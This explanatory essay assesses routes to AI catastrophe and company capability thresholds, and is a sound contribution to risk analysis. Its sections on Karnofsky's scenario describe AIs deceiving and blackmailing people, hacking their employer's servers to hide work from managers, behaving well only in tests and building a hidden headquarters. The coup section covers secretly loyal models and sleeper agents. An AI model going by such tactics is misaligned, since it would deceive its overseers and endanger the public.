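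Nearly everyone in the collaboration worked on theory. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had begun as a critic of Drexler's ideas, led the only experimental team. In ten months the team obtained only a few blurred images of the diamond surface, and without a clear image nobody could tell whether the carbon atoms had landed in the right place. The practical difficulty was repairing the microscope's tip when it lost its shape. On silicon the team could do this on the spot, but on diamond they had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. They turned to silicon instead and operated a tiny mechanical switch. The work on diamond seems to have ended in the early 2010s without anyone placing a single pair of atoms.

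This is good evidence that molecular manufacturing is not nearly ready, but poor evidence that it is impossible, since one small and underfunded programme tried one material. Other approaches have done better. Chemists have built molecular motors and an arm that picks up a molecule and puts it down elsewhere, and biologists have folded DNA into boxes and simple robots. But Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used scanning probes, the instruments that move single atoms, to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. At the present rate of research, titotal would not expect nanofactories for at least 60 years, if they ever arrive. Enthusiasts have been far too optimistic before. For example, Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that the technology would arrive by 2010.

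Several people replied under the review that the human rate of progress was irrelevant. One commenter asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, and thought some kind of general-purpose nanofactory was about 95% likely to be possible in principle. titotal was also more than 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria could exist, but didn't know how much more impressive. The two therefore nearly agreed about what was physically possible, but disagreed about how much experimenting it would take to find a working design.

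### Designing without trial and error

Yudkowsky's story requires the first parts to work almost as soon as they arrive. If the AI had to order thousands of variants and study the failures, it would need a laboratory, staff and time, and someone might question the purpose of the work. *AGI Ruin* accepts part of this. It states that training an AI on a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be impractical, so an AI would have to build it by applying what it had learned from other problems.

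Yudkowsky cites protein folding as evidence that this is possible. Critics had doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and then DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large collection of protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. No such collection exists for machines that nobody has built, so we cannot infer from AlphaFold 2's success how well an AI could predict their behaviour.

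Calculating that behaviour from the laws of physics does not solve the problem. The equations of quantum mechanics are known, but titotal explains that they are too hard to solve exactly for anything but the simplest systems. Physicists use approximations, but good simulations can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and their results may be wrong, as the conflicting studies of the germanium tool suggest. By contrast, an AI learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games in a minute and determine the winner of each with certainty.

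Small errors also add up when a machine has many parts. If an AI had a 99% chance of predicting each part correctly, independently of the others, a machine with 100 new parts would have about a 37% chance of working at the first attempt. At 90% accuracy, the chance would be about one in 38,000. Spare parts and fault-tolerant designs, both of which living cells use, would improve these odds but make the machine more complicated.

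Experiments limit how much intelligence can speed up the work. If they take up a fraction *f* of a project's time, making all the thinking instantaneous speeds up the project by a factor of 1/*f*. When experiments take half the time, titotal's 60 years become 30, and when they take a tenth, 60 years become six. But a superintelligence might also reduce the laboratory work, because a better scientist chooses more informative experiments and needs fewer of them. Nobody knows how large that reduction would be, and most of the disagreement about this route is about its size.

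titotal sees a dilemma for an AI that wants to keep the work secret. If it hires people to do the experiments, the work goes at a human pace. If it wants to do without them, it needs a large automated laboratory, which people would have to build first. The commenter answered that people following expert instructions need not be slow, and that a million superintelligences "with an obedient human nation of servants" could perhaps build the laboratory within a year or two. titotal doubted that so many superintelligences would cooperate, and expected someone in the obedient nation to talk.

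### What AI can now design

When titotal wrote the review in 2023, AI sped up titotal's own research mainly by helping with code and paperwork. AI can do much more now. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes how AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had defeated people. It is no longer reasonable to doubt that an AI can have an original idea. But a computer can check a proof against formal rules, whereas somebody has to make a new protein and test it.

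A recent experiment with proteins shows how well AI designs now work when they are physically made. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five medically important human proteins. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, a partner company, Onava, made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) showed signs of attaching. Each target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for a single target and another target had only one.

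Such work used to need specialised biology models, so it is striking that a chatbot's successor can do it at all. GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but one specialised model still chose the sequences of amino acids, the units that make up proteins, and two others picked the candidates worth making. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. The two tests were separate, so the comparison is rough.

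The models succeeded much more often when they started from something that already worked. In a further test, they rewrote parts of existing antibody fragments, and about two thirds of the new versions still attached to their targets. The tasks differ in other ways besides novelty, but this pattern is what one would expect if prediction gets harder further from known examples. The small proteins also have to do far less than a molecular factory would. They only have to stick to something, and Faisal points out that the study does not show whether they do anything useful once attached.

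Suppose each part of a new machine had the same 10.9% chance of working, which is a generous assumption. A machine with five such parts would have about a 1 in 65,000 chance of working on the first attempt. If the AI designed 50 versions of each part, it would have a 98% chance of producing at least one working version of each. But it would not know which versions worked until somebody tested them. Producing many designs therefore makes up for a low success rate only if testing them also takes few resources.

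Scientists already report this problem. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey of 637 researchers with records of how people use Google's AI. The researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall cautions that the survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. The backlogs may also have grown only because ideas now arrive faster, rather than because experiments have slowed.

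Automated laboratories could clear the backlog, but they are expensive and, according to the biomedical data scientist James Zou, whom Hall interviewed, can mostly run only certain chemistry experiments. Simulated tests cannot yet fully replace laboratory ones either. OpenAI acknowledged in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* (2025) that computer-only tests of protein models often have limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

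### The weakest link

The weakest step in this scenario is getting from a design to a working machine with few experiments and without anyone noticing. Some version of the machine may well be physically possible, and AI can plainly produce new ideas. Companies already make molecules to order, so getting the first parts made is a comparatively small obstacle. But nobody has shown that an AI, or anyone else, can design a complicated molecular system unlike anything in nature and have it work when first built. In this scenario, that would have to happen again with each generation of machines until one could copy itself outdoors.

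The link would be much stronger if a molecular device with many new interacting parts worked at the first or second attempt, especially if its designers had no measurements of similar devices to learn from. A simple molecular builder that made a better builder would be even stronger evidence. Higher success rates for proteins that only have to attach to a target would count for less, because laboratories have already measured so many proteins. Cheap automated laboratories that could run almost any experiment would also strengthen the link, because they would make it less important to get the design right the first time.

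Ruling out the link permanently would be harder because, as titotal notes, it is very hard to prove that a technology that obeys the laws of physics will never work. But the link would look much weaker if AI models became far better at mathematics and programming while their success rate on unfamiliar molecules hardly moved, or if that rate rose only when laboratories supplied more data. Either result would suggest that intelligence cannot replace experiments, and an AI that must run many experiments will find it hard to keep them secret.

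Secrecy matters less if the AI can already use a country's laboratories and people, as in the commenter's scenario. The commenter also allowed that superintelligences might invent nanotechnology only after taking over. In that case, nanotechnology could still end an AI's dependence on people, but the AI would first have to gain power by some other means.

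## Taking power by ordinary means

An AI that needs laboratories and workers to build a decisive weapon must gain control of them without that weapon. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) describes a way to do this that requires neither an invention nor superhuman intelligence. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, leaves aside why AI systems might attack people and asks only whether they would win, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thinks AIs with roughly human abilities could do this if there were enough of them and they worked together.

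In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky advises anyone who doubts the idea of superintelligence to set it aside. In his view, the whole case for extreme concern still holds if AI never becomes smarter than a person, because AIs, unlike people, can be copied.

### Counting the copies

It takes far more computing power to train an AI model than to run it, so the computers that trained a model can afterwards run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needs of a human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations and that one copy, working at about a person's pace, uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power that went into training would then pay for

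10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 317 million years.

Spread over a year, that is 317 million copies. Karnofsky says "several hundred million", which is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The comparison with people understates the labour, because a copy could work around the clock, or about 8,770 hours a year, while a full-time employee works perhaps 2,000. At that rate, 317 million copies would work as many hours as 1.4 billion full-time employees.

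Both inputs are generous for around 2036, the date he has in mind. According to his footnotes, 10³⁰ operations is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of what will be available by then, and 10¹⁴ a second is a tenth of the central estimate of what a copy would need. With the central figures, the same division gives about 3 million copies. Karnofsky answers that on Cotra's central assumptions human-level AI would arrive later, when its makers had more computers, so there would be more copies, not fewer. He also assumes that computing becomes much cheaper. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output.

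*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day on the chips it used for running models. If each copy of an AI worker needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, those chips could run 1.2 million copies. If each needed 10¹⁵, which Epoch takes as the computing power of a human brain, they could run only about 100,000.

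Epoch prefers to count tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. It estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 produced as many as 80 million people would. But the model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which would make its daily output equal to that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two approaches to estimate 7 million workers, with a very wide margin of error.

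| Computing power | Needed for one worker | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ operations over a year (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ a second | 317 million |
| The same | 10¹⁵ a second | 32 million |
| 10²⁵ operations a day (OpenAI in 2025) | 10¹⁴ a second | 1.2 million |
| The same | 10¹⁵ a second | 116,000 |
| 19 trillion tokens a day (GPT-5 in 2025) | 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |

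Epoch AI stresses that these workers could do only some of the tasks that people do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. Still, the figures make Karnofsky's number look less far-fetched. By his method, OpenAI would have needed about 270 times as much computing power in 2025 to reach it. A company that started from OpenAI's 2025 level and doubled its computing power every year would get there in about eight years, before 2036. OpenAI's spending on computing roughly doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025, although Epoch warns that such growth might slow.

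The same figures also count against Karnofsky's idea that a huge workforce becomes available as soon as training ends. Epoch estimates that OpenAI already used about 44% of its computing power to run models, so moving every chip to that work would have little more than doubled the number of AI workers. If companies keep dividing their computing power this way, the number of AI workers will grow over years, along with the companies' business, and people will have longer to see how they behave.

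### From copies to a stronghold

A company can switch off the AI copies on its servers, so Karnofsky discusses in an appendix how they might put themselves out of reach. He expects people to do most of the early work, because AI is profitable and companies will use it everywhere, including in robots and weapons. Hostile AIs would mostly behave well during this period, like would-be rebels who know that an isolated uprising would fail. The AIs would need an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories.

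The AIs could pay for a site of their own by trading in financial markets or by selling what they design. They could hack their own employer's computers so that managers see the copies working on company projects while they use the servers for something else. They could recruit people by deception, by blackmail, or with an honest promise to treat helpers well once the AIs are in charge. These allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names, which would look like ordinary business to the authorities. Once the site was strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. The AIs could then build weapons in overwhelming numbers, disable other people's computers and equipment, or develop something like a biological weapon.

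Karnofsky thinks a world that had deliberately kept human-level AI scarce would be vulnerable in a different way, because most of its computers would be available to an escaped AI. Carl Shulman, who advised him on the essay, calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could hack or rent a few servers, copy itself, earn money and rent more, while looking like a group of people with a trading business.

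Criminals and spies already steal money, break into computers, blackmail officials and hide behind front companies, and AI models have already broken into outside systems. The steps up to the headquarters need no invention apart from the AI itself. The last step does, because it requires factories that make robots and weapons without human workers. An AI with human allies could postpone that step, but it would depend on people until the factories were running.

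AI copies might earn money more slowly than their number suggests. One reader of the essay pointed out that a new medicine or machine needs prototypes, trials, regulators' approval and customers. Trading avoids these delays, but a million copies trading in the same markets would compete for the same profits.

The headquarters would also be hard to hide if it were large. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could run in a relatively small space, perhaps underground. On Epoch's figures, each of OpenAI's chips did enough useful work in 2025 to run two or three of Karnofsky's copies, and such a chip draws about 500 watts. A million copies would need some 400,000 chips and 200 megawatts, the output of a small power station. All 317 million would need about 66 gigawatts, roughly twice the average electricity demand of the United Kingdom. Ten thousand copies could run on two megawatts,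 which would not stand out. Better chips will lower these figures, but with hardware like that of 2025, nearly the whole AI population would have to run on computers that people own and can switch off. The plan therefore depends on deceiving those owners or winning them over.

### Cooperation, detection and rivals

Karnofsky openly assumes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for other essays. His argument depends heavily on this assumption. One reader replied that his tactics seem to require something like a central strategy engine, which would keep an accurate model of the whole world and direct everyone else, and that developers would probably notice an AI acquiring such abilities. Another compared the AI copies to new staff. A manager suddenly given a thousand analysts would have to decide who does what and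 in which order, and a million would be harder to manage.

Copies of one model have an advantage over human conspirators because their shared training should make each good at predicting what the others will do. Their similarity can also work against them. Nearly all the copies will join a plot if the model is inclined to, but hardly any will if it is not. Developers can also put the same model into thousands of staged situations to see whether it ever misbehaves, which nobody could do with a human suspect. However, a model that recognises a test may behave well only in tests.

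Governments might not notice in time that AIs were preparing to take power. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he points out that in civil wars and revolutions people go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. The comparison is imperfect, because rebels don't usually depend on machines that the government can turn off. The reader who raised the management problem gave a better reason to worry. If the United States and China both regard AI as decisive for their security, each may build secret sites for it, hardened against missiles and hackers, with their own power supply and a staff cut off from the outside world. An AI could then use one of these sites as its headquarters instead of having to build its own.

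Rival AIs are the most serious difficulty. Karnofsky, like Yudkowsky and Soares, answers that AIs on every side might work together against people, in which case the outcome would depend on the total strength of AIs relative to that of people. But AIs that different companies and states have trained for different purposes would need a reason to prefer each other to the people they work for, and they could all lack human aims without sharing aims with each other.

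Karnofsky also describes the opposite case to Wiblin and Harris, a good ending in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people keep criminals in check today. The argument from numbers applies equally well to this case. It gives good reason to think that a large enough population of AIs could decide who governs the world, but it doesn't establish which side most of them would take.

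### What the conquistadors had

An AI might be able to take over without first having more power than the rest of the world combined, though many people assume otherwise. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) offers three men as evidence. Each conquered far more than the size of his force should have allowed, with weapons that were better than the enemy's but not overwhelmingly so.

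Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec Empire in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, part of a Macmillan history textbook. Francisco Pizarro did much the same to the Incas some years later. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, and had done so by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, was usually outnumbered, and fought enemies whose technology was close to his own.

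Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of this. If Cortés had given his equipment to five hundred local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo suggests that the invaders also had experience. Spain and Portugal had been making such conquests for generations, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The people they attacked had never met anything like it and misjudged what the newcomers would dare to do, so Pizarro was able to kidnap the Inca emperor. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might need no new physical technology, only better software for drones, hacking, intelligence and propaganda, and a similar edge in cunning.

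People who object to this precedent usually point to smallpox. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* attributes the fall of Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, as much to an epidemic as to Spanish arms and strategy. Matthew Barnett, who disputed the comparison in the comments, went further and called disease the main cause. Among the Incas, smallpox killed the emperor and his heir and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived. If this is right, the precedent supports fears about pandemics but is little evidence of what cunning can achieve.

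Kokotajlo answered that even if disease removed 90% of the Aztecs' strength, a force that had seemed to defeat an enemy 10,000 times its size would still have defeated one 1,000 times its size, which is astonishing. Barnett replied that strength does not shrink in proportion to population. A state that loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command, its harvests and its will to fight, and it may hardly be a state any longer. Kokotajlo first added a caveat about times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories of the conquests. Disease cannot explain Afonso's victories, although he captured ports and did not conquer whole civilisations.

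The conquerors also had local allies, which matters more for AI. Most of the people who fought on Cortés's side came from local peoples who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, so "six hundred men conquered an empire" leaves out most of his army. The East India Company won Bengal in a similar way in 1757, after the commander of the ruler's army agreed to change sides. An AI that followed these examples would help some people defeat others and come out of the war in charge, rather than fight humanity as a whole.

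The Aztecs could not reach Spain, but people can reach the data centres, so the conquistadors had a large advantage that an AI would lack. A technological gap doesn't always lead to conquest, either. Japan faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s, learned what it needed from them and stayed independent. Kokotajlo also picked his cases because the small side won. He argues that three such victories by forces from one corner of Europe within a few decades can't be luck. He may be right, but that doesn't show how often small forces lose. His cases refute the idea that only an overwhelming force can take over, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a takeover is.

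### A coup with few accomplices

The human allies in these stories might be giving the AI orders rather than being duped by it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country, and that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Coups are among the oldest ways of taking power, but the need for other people's cooperation has always limited them. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to obey, officials to run the government and workers to turn up.

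Needing many accomplices makes a plot to seize power fragile. If each of a thousand accomplices independently has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that none of them does is about one in 23,000. With ten accomplices, it is about 90%. Human soldiers may also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a general strike can make a country ungovernable. AI systems that do the work of soldiers and civil servants would remove these checks.

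Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways in which such systems might come to serve one person. A head of state could insist that military robots put the leader's orders above the law. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to a particular person. Because each generation of AI increasingly helps build the next, that loyalty could pass from model to model and eventually into military systems. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their real aims until the right moment. A few executives or officials could also keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack while everyone else had only weaker ones.

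Their fictional example is set in 2030. Dr. Nathan Reeves, the head of a government AI project, replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. He orders them to build secret loyalty to him into every later system, including those that run American drones and tanks. When the president moves towards war, robots surround the White House and the generals find they cannot call them off.

Some coups would require more new technology than others. Reeves needs combat robots that can hold a city. He needs more of them than any army has today, though not an entire robot army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. An elected leader who uses AI to watch opponents, write propaganda and find gaps in the constitution needs no robots, but still needs police, judges and soldiers to cooperate. In general, the less new technology a coup uses, the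 more people it has to involve, and the more it resembles coups that societies already know how to resist.

A plotter who uses AIs instead of people to seize power has to trust the AIs. In a discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, one participant observed that the plotter could not easily have people supervise them, because most people would oppose the coup. If the AIs had aims of their own, they could keep the power they had seized. Another participant added that the AIs might find it convenient to leave a human leader in place for a while, still believing that they were obedient. This risk should deter a careful plotter, but it is not much comfort to anyone else, because the AIs would hold power if the plotter lost control of them.

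A more hopeful objection is that the AI might refuse to help with a coup. Developers already train models to refuse to help with bombs, and they could do the same for coups. However, the most worrying plotters are the people in charge of the training. The proposed safeguards therefore rely heavily on outside audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, and security that stops insiders from tampering with a model. One commenter feared that leaders would instead respond to the risk by putting their own allies in charge of the AI companies before somebody else did.

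Seizing one country would be at most a catastrophe, and not yet an existential one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that a person who wanted to rule the world might do best to begin with a coup in the country that leads in AI. But the new ruler would still face other states, some with nuclear weapons and AI systems of their own, and the coup would not have disarmed them. There is a stronger case that such a regime would be permanent, because AI officials might not grow old, quarrel or change sides as a dictator's human supporters do.

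### Losing control without an attack

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future without anyone seizing power, through a long series of sensible decisions to let AI do things better and more cheaply. In their account, no AI has to plot or be much more capable than the one before it.

Kulveit and colleagues start by explaining why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But they think the more important reason is that these institutions cannot function without us. For more than a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which they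 earn mainly by doing work that companies need.

States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. A state that doesn't need its people can more easily ignore them. The standard examples are "rentier states", which live on oil or other income that doesn't come from their citizens' work. They collect little tax and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If its police and army were also automated, it would lose another restraint, since even the harshest regimes have had to worry that their own troops might refuse an order.

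Kulveit and colleagues think competition would drive the process. Companies that insist on human judgement will lose business to those that don't, and countries that insist on it will fall behind their rivals. Parents and employers who expect AI to take over a skill will stop investing in teaching it to people, which makes the expectation come true. People also cannot rely on one institution to rescue another. They might ask the government to protect their jobs, but the companies that profit from AI will have money to spend on influencing politics and public opinion.

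Two outcomes are possible. In the milder one, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps on dividends or a state income, while the economy grows rapidly in directions they no longer choose. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. Either outcome would be existential if it could not be reversed. The milder one requires only AI that does most office work and makes most decisions. The harsher one also requires robots that can farm, mine and build. Several takeover stories depend on such robots too, but here people would build them openly and for profit.

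Norway is evidence against the strongest version of the oil comparison. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a large income that citizens do not earn. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials. No society has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people, so there is no precedent for what institutions would do in one that could.

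The best objection comes from Jedlička's (2026) sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which the loss of control reinforces itself and almost none in which it provokes resistance, so in their account people become irrelevant without a serious fight. Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. The people whom AI displaces next will often be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the outcome to differ between countries, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy.

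A small model shows what is at stake in this disagreement. Suppose people still control a share h of the decisions that matter. Each year, competition transfers a fraction a of that share to AI systems, and resistance wins some of it back. Resistance can recover only what people have lost, which is 1 − h, and people need influence to recover anything, so let the yearly gain be b × h × (1 − h). Human control stops falling when the loss equals the gain, which happens at

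h = 1 − a/b.

If competition takes 5% a year and b is 10%, people end up with half the control. If b is 5% or less, their share falls towards zero. Jedlička is right that leaving resistance out of the model makes the outcome look more certain than it is. But adding resistance can lead to a good outcome only if the resistance is strong enough, and nobody has measured b or the rate at which competition takes control.

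History is less encouraging than Jedlička's examples suggest. The machine-breakers organised but failed to stop the spread of machines. Strikes succeed when an employer cannot easily replace the strikers, and AI would make replacing them easier. So the timing of resistance matters as much as its strength. People have bargaining power while companies and armies still need them, and they may have much less later. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with good enough AI surveillance might stop a protest before it grew.

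### Many small harms

In a related argument, Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" kind of existential catastrophe, in which harms that would normally count as social or ethical problems build up until they pass a critical threshold. Philosophers have usually pictured such a catastrophe as one decisive event. In her main scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, a "perfect storm" of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violated rights slowly weakens society's ability to cope, and then a further shock makes it collapse permanently. Chin describes the same pattern as one with many actors and no single agent or defining event to blame. In Chin's closely related case of AI displacing human labour, protection depends mostly on how society absorbs AI and looks after people's needs.

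The idea predates the current generation of AI. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas argued that researchers paid too much attention to hazards, such as an asteroid or a hostile AI, and too little to how vulnerable and exposed societies were. A modest hazard that a sturdy civilisation would survive can destroy a fragile one. Suppose, for illustration, that the frequency of shocks of at least a given size falls with the square of that size. If a society becomes able to withstand only half as large a shock, it will face shocks too large for it four times as often, even though the overall pattern of shocks has not changed.

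The harms in this route are all familiar, from fraud, propaganda, unemployment and repression to the pandemics and wars that might cause the final collapse. Its weakness is the claim that the collapse would be irreversible. Karnofsky, who fears an organised AI attack, is much less worried about unemployment, misinformation and similar ills. He points out that civilisation came through two world wars and enormous changes in how people live without seeming to come close to collapse. That record covers only the shocks that have occurred, and societies could become more fragile than they were in the twentieth century. But if a society broke down under accumulated harms, some people would still want to rebuild it, and Kasirzadeh would have to explain why they would fail. Kulveit and colleagues do offer an explanation, which is that the institutions would still be working but would no longer serve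 people.

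## How safety policies separate known dangers from new ones

AI companies have to take a position on known and new methods of harm because their safety policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic each set two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, one for known weapons and one mainly for new ones.

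### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as one that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. "Critical" capability brings a meaningful risk of a new route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The levels for biological and chemical weapons are as follows.

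| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Help people with only basic technical training to create known threats | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| What OpenAI fears | More frequent terrorist attacks with known agents | Millions of deaths, with few defences available |
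| What OpenAI has to do | Tighten security, and add safeguards against misuse before release | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level without producing a new weapon. It would qualify if it could operate laboratory equipment and make a regulated pathogen, one already under legal control, without human help. Only the automation would be new, but OpenAI has good reason to take it as seriously as a new pathogen, because terrorists often lack skilled helpers and a misaligned AI would otherwise need people to do the physical work.

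The levels for cybersecurity follow a similar pattern. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many cyberattacks people can carry out. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (software flaws unknown to defenders) in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies. OpenAI also sets levels for AI that improves itself. One sign of Critical capability would be progress that is new only in its speed, with a new generation of model taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

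OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, and it did so in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had already paused some training for two weeks after two of its models broke into Hugging Face. It now required stricter isolation for work with Astra and automatic monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 but judged the new safeguards good enough for release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra was available, with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

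Less than four weeks passed between the first determination and the release. A Critical rating therefore delays a model until OpenAI is satisfied with the safeguards, which may not take long. In 2025 the company had not yet specified what safeguards would satisfy it, so it had to decide that when it already had a Critical model.

The wording of OpenAI's biology thresholds has changed little. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with new laws, sorts models into three tiers, and the upper two repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical wording for biology almost exactly. At the time, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, but in September it still used the 2025 cybersecurity threshold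 to rate Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage, with contained environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

### What "net new" means

OpenAI sets High and Critical levels for an area only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A known method of harm can lead to a net new outcome, because OpenAI applies the term to any outcome that existing tools without advanced AI, such as those available in 2021, could not produce at that scale, for that cost or in the hands of that kind of attacker.

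Suppose a government laboratory could have made a certain pathogen in 2021, but a person with basic training could not. If an AI model enables that person to make it, the outcome is net new even though the pathogen is old. The same is true if the model enables a gang that could attack ten hospitals' computers to attack a thousand, or makes an attack that only a rich state could afford cheap enough for a small group. The criterion measures uplift. Read literally, it would count even an attack that became slightly cheaper, so the requirement of severe harm has to exclude trivial cases.

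The fixed comparison with 2021 keeps small improvements from adding up unnoticed. If each of five successive models made a novice 20% more likely to succeed than the model before it, together they would multiply the novice's chances by about 2.5. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor could miss this because each step would look small. The disadvantage is that a model may offer a great deal of uplift over the tools of 2021 but very little over other models an attacker could use today.

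OpenAI does not set High and Critical levels for some known dangers. It lists nuclear and radiological weapons among the areas that need more research. In its later framework, OpenAI explains that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, which makes the risk hard to study, and that a bomb-maker would still need fissile material and special equipment.

The other criteria exclude much of what people fear from a superintelligence. OpenAI counts a risk as plausible only if it can identify a causal pathway to the harm, and as measurable only if it can test for the ability involved. A weapon that nobody has thought of meets neither condition. Gradual disempowerment also fits badly, because its harms are not immediate and no test of a single model would measure how much influence people were losing. These limits are sensible for a policy that engineers use to decide what to test, but they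 mean that readers can infer little from the list of tracked dangers about how likely the untracked ones are.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and "novel" ones (CB-2). A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic therefore assumes that known weapons could be enough for a catastrophe if more people could make them.

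CB-2 has changed more. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, applied it to models that could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, to use weapons whose potential damage went "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Apart from the heading, the wording did not require the weapon to be new, and it defined a novel danger by the size of the harm.

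Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May, in version 3.3, saying the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic was asking whether a model could "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. The test imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model reaches CB-2 if it lets this team do everything from designing an agent to using it, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A weapon counts if its effects would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

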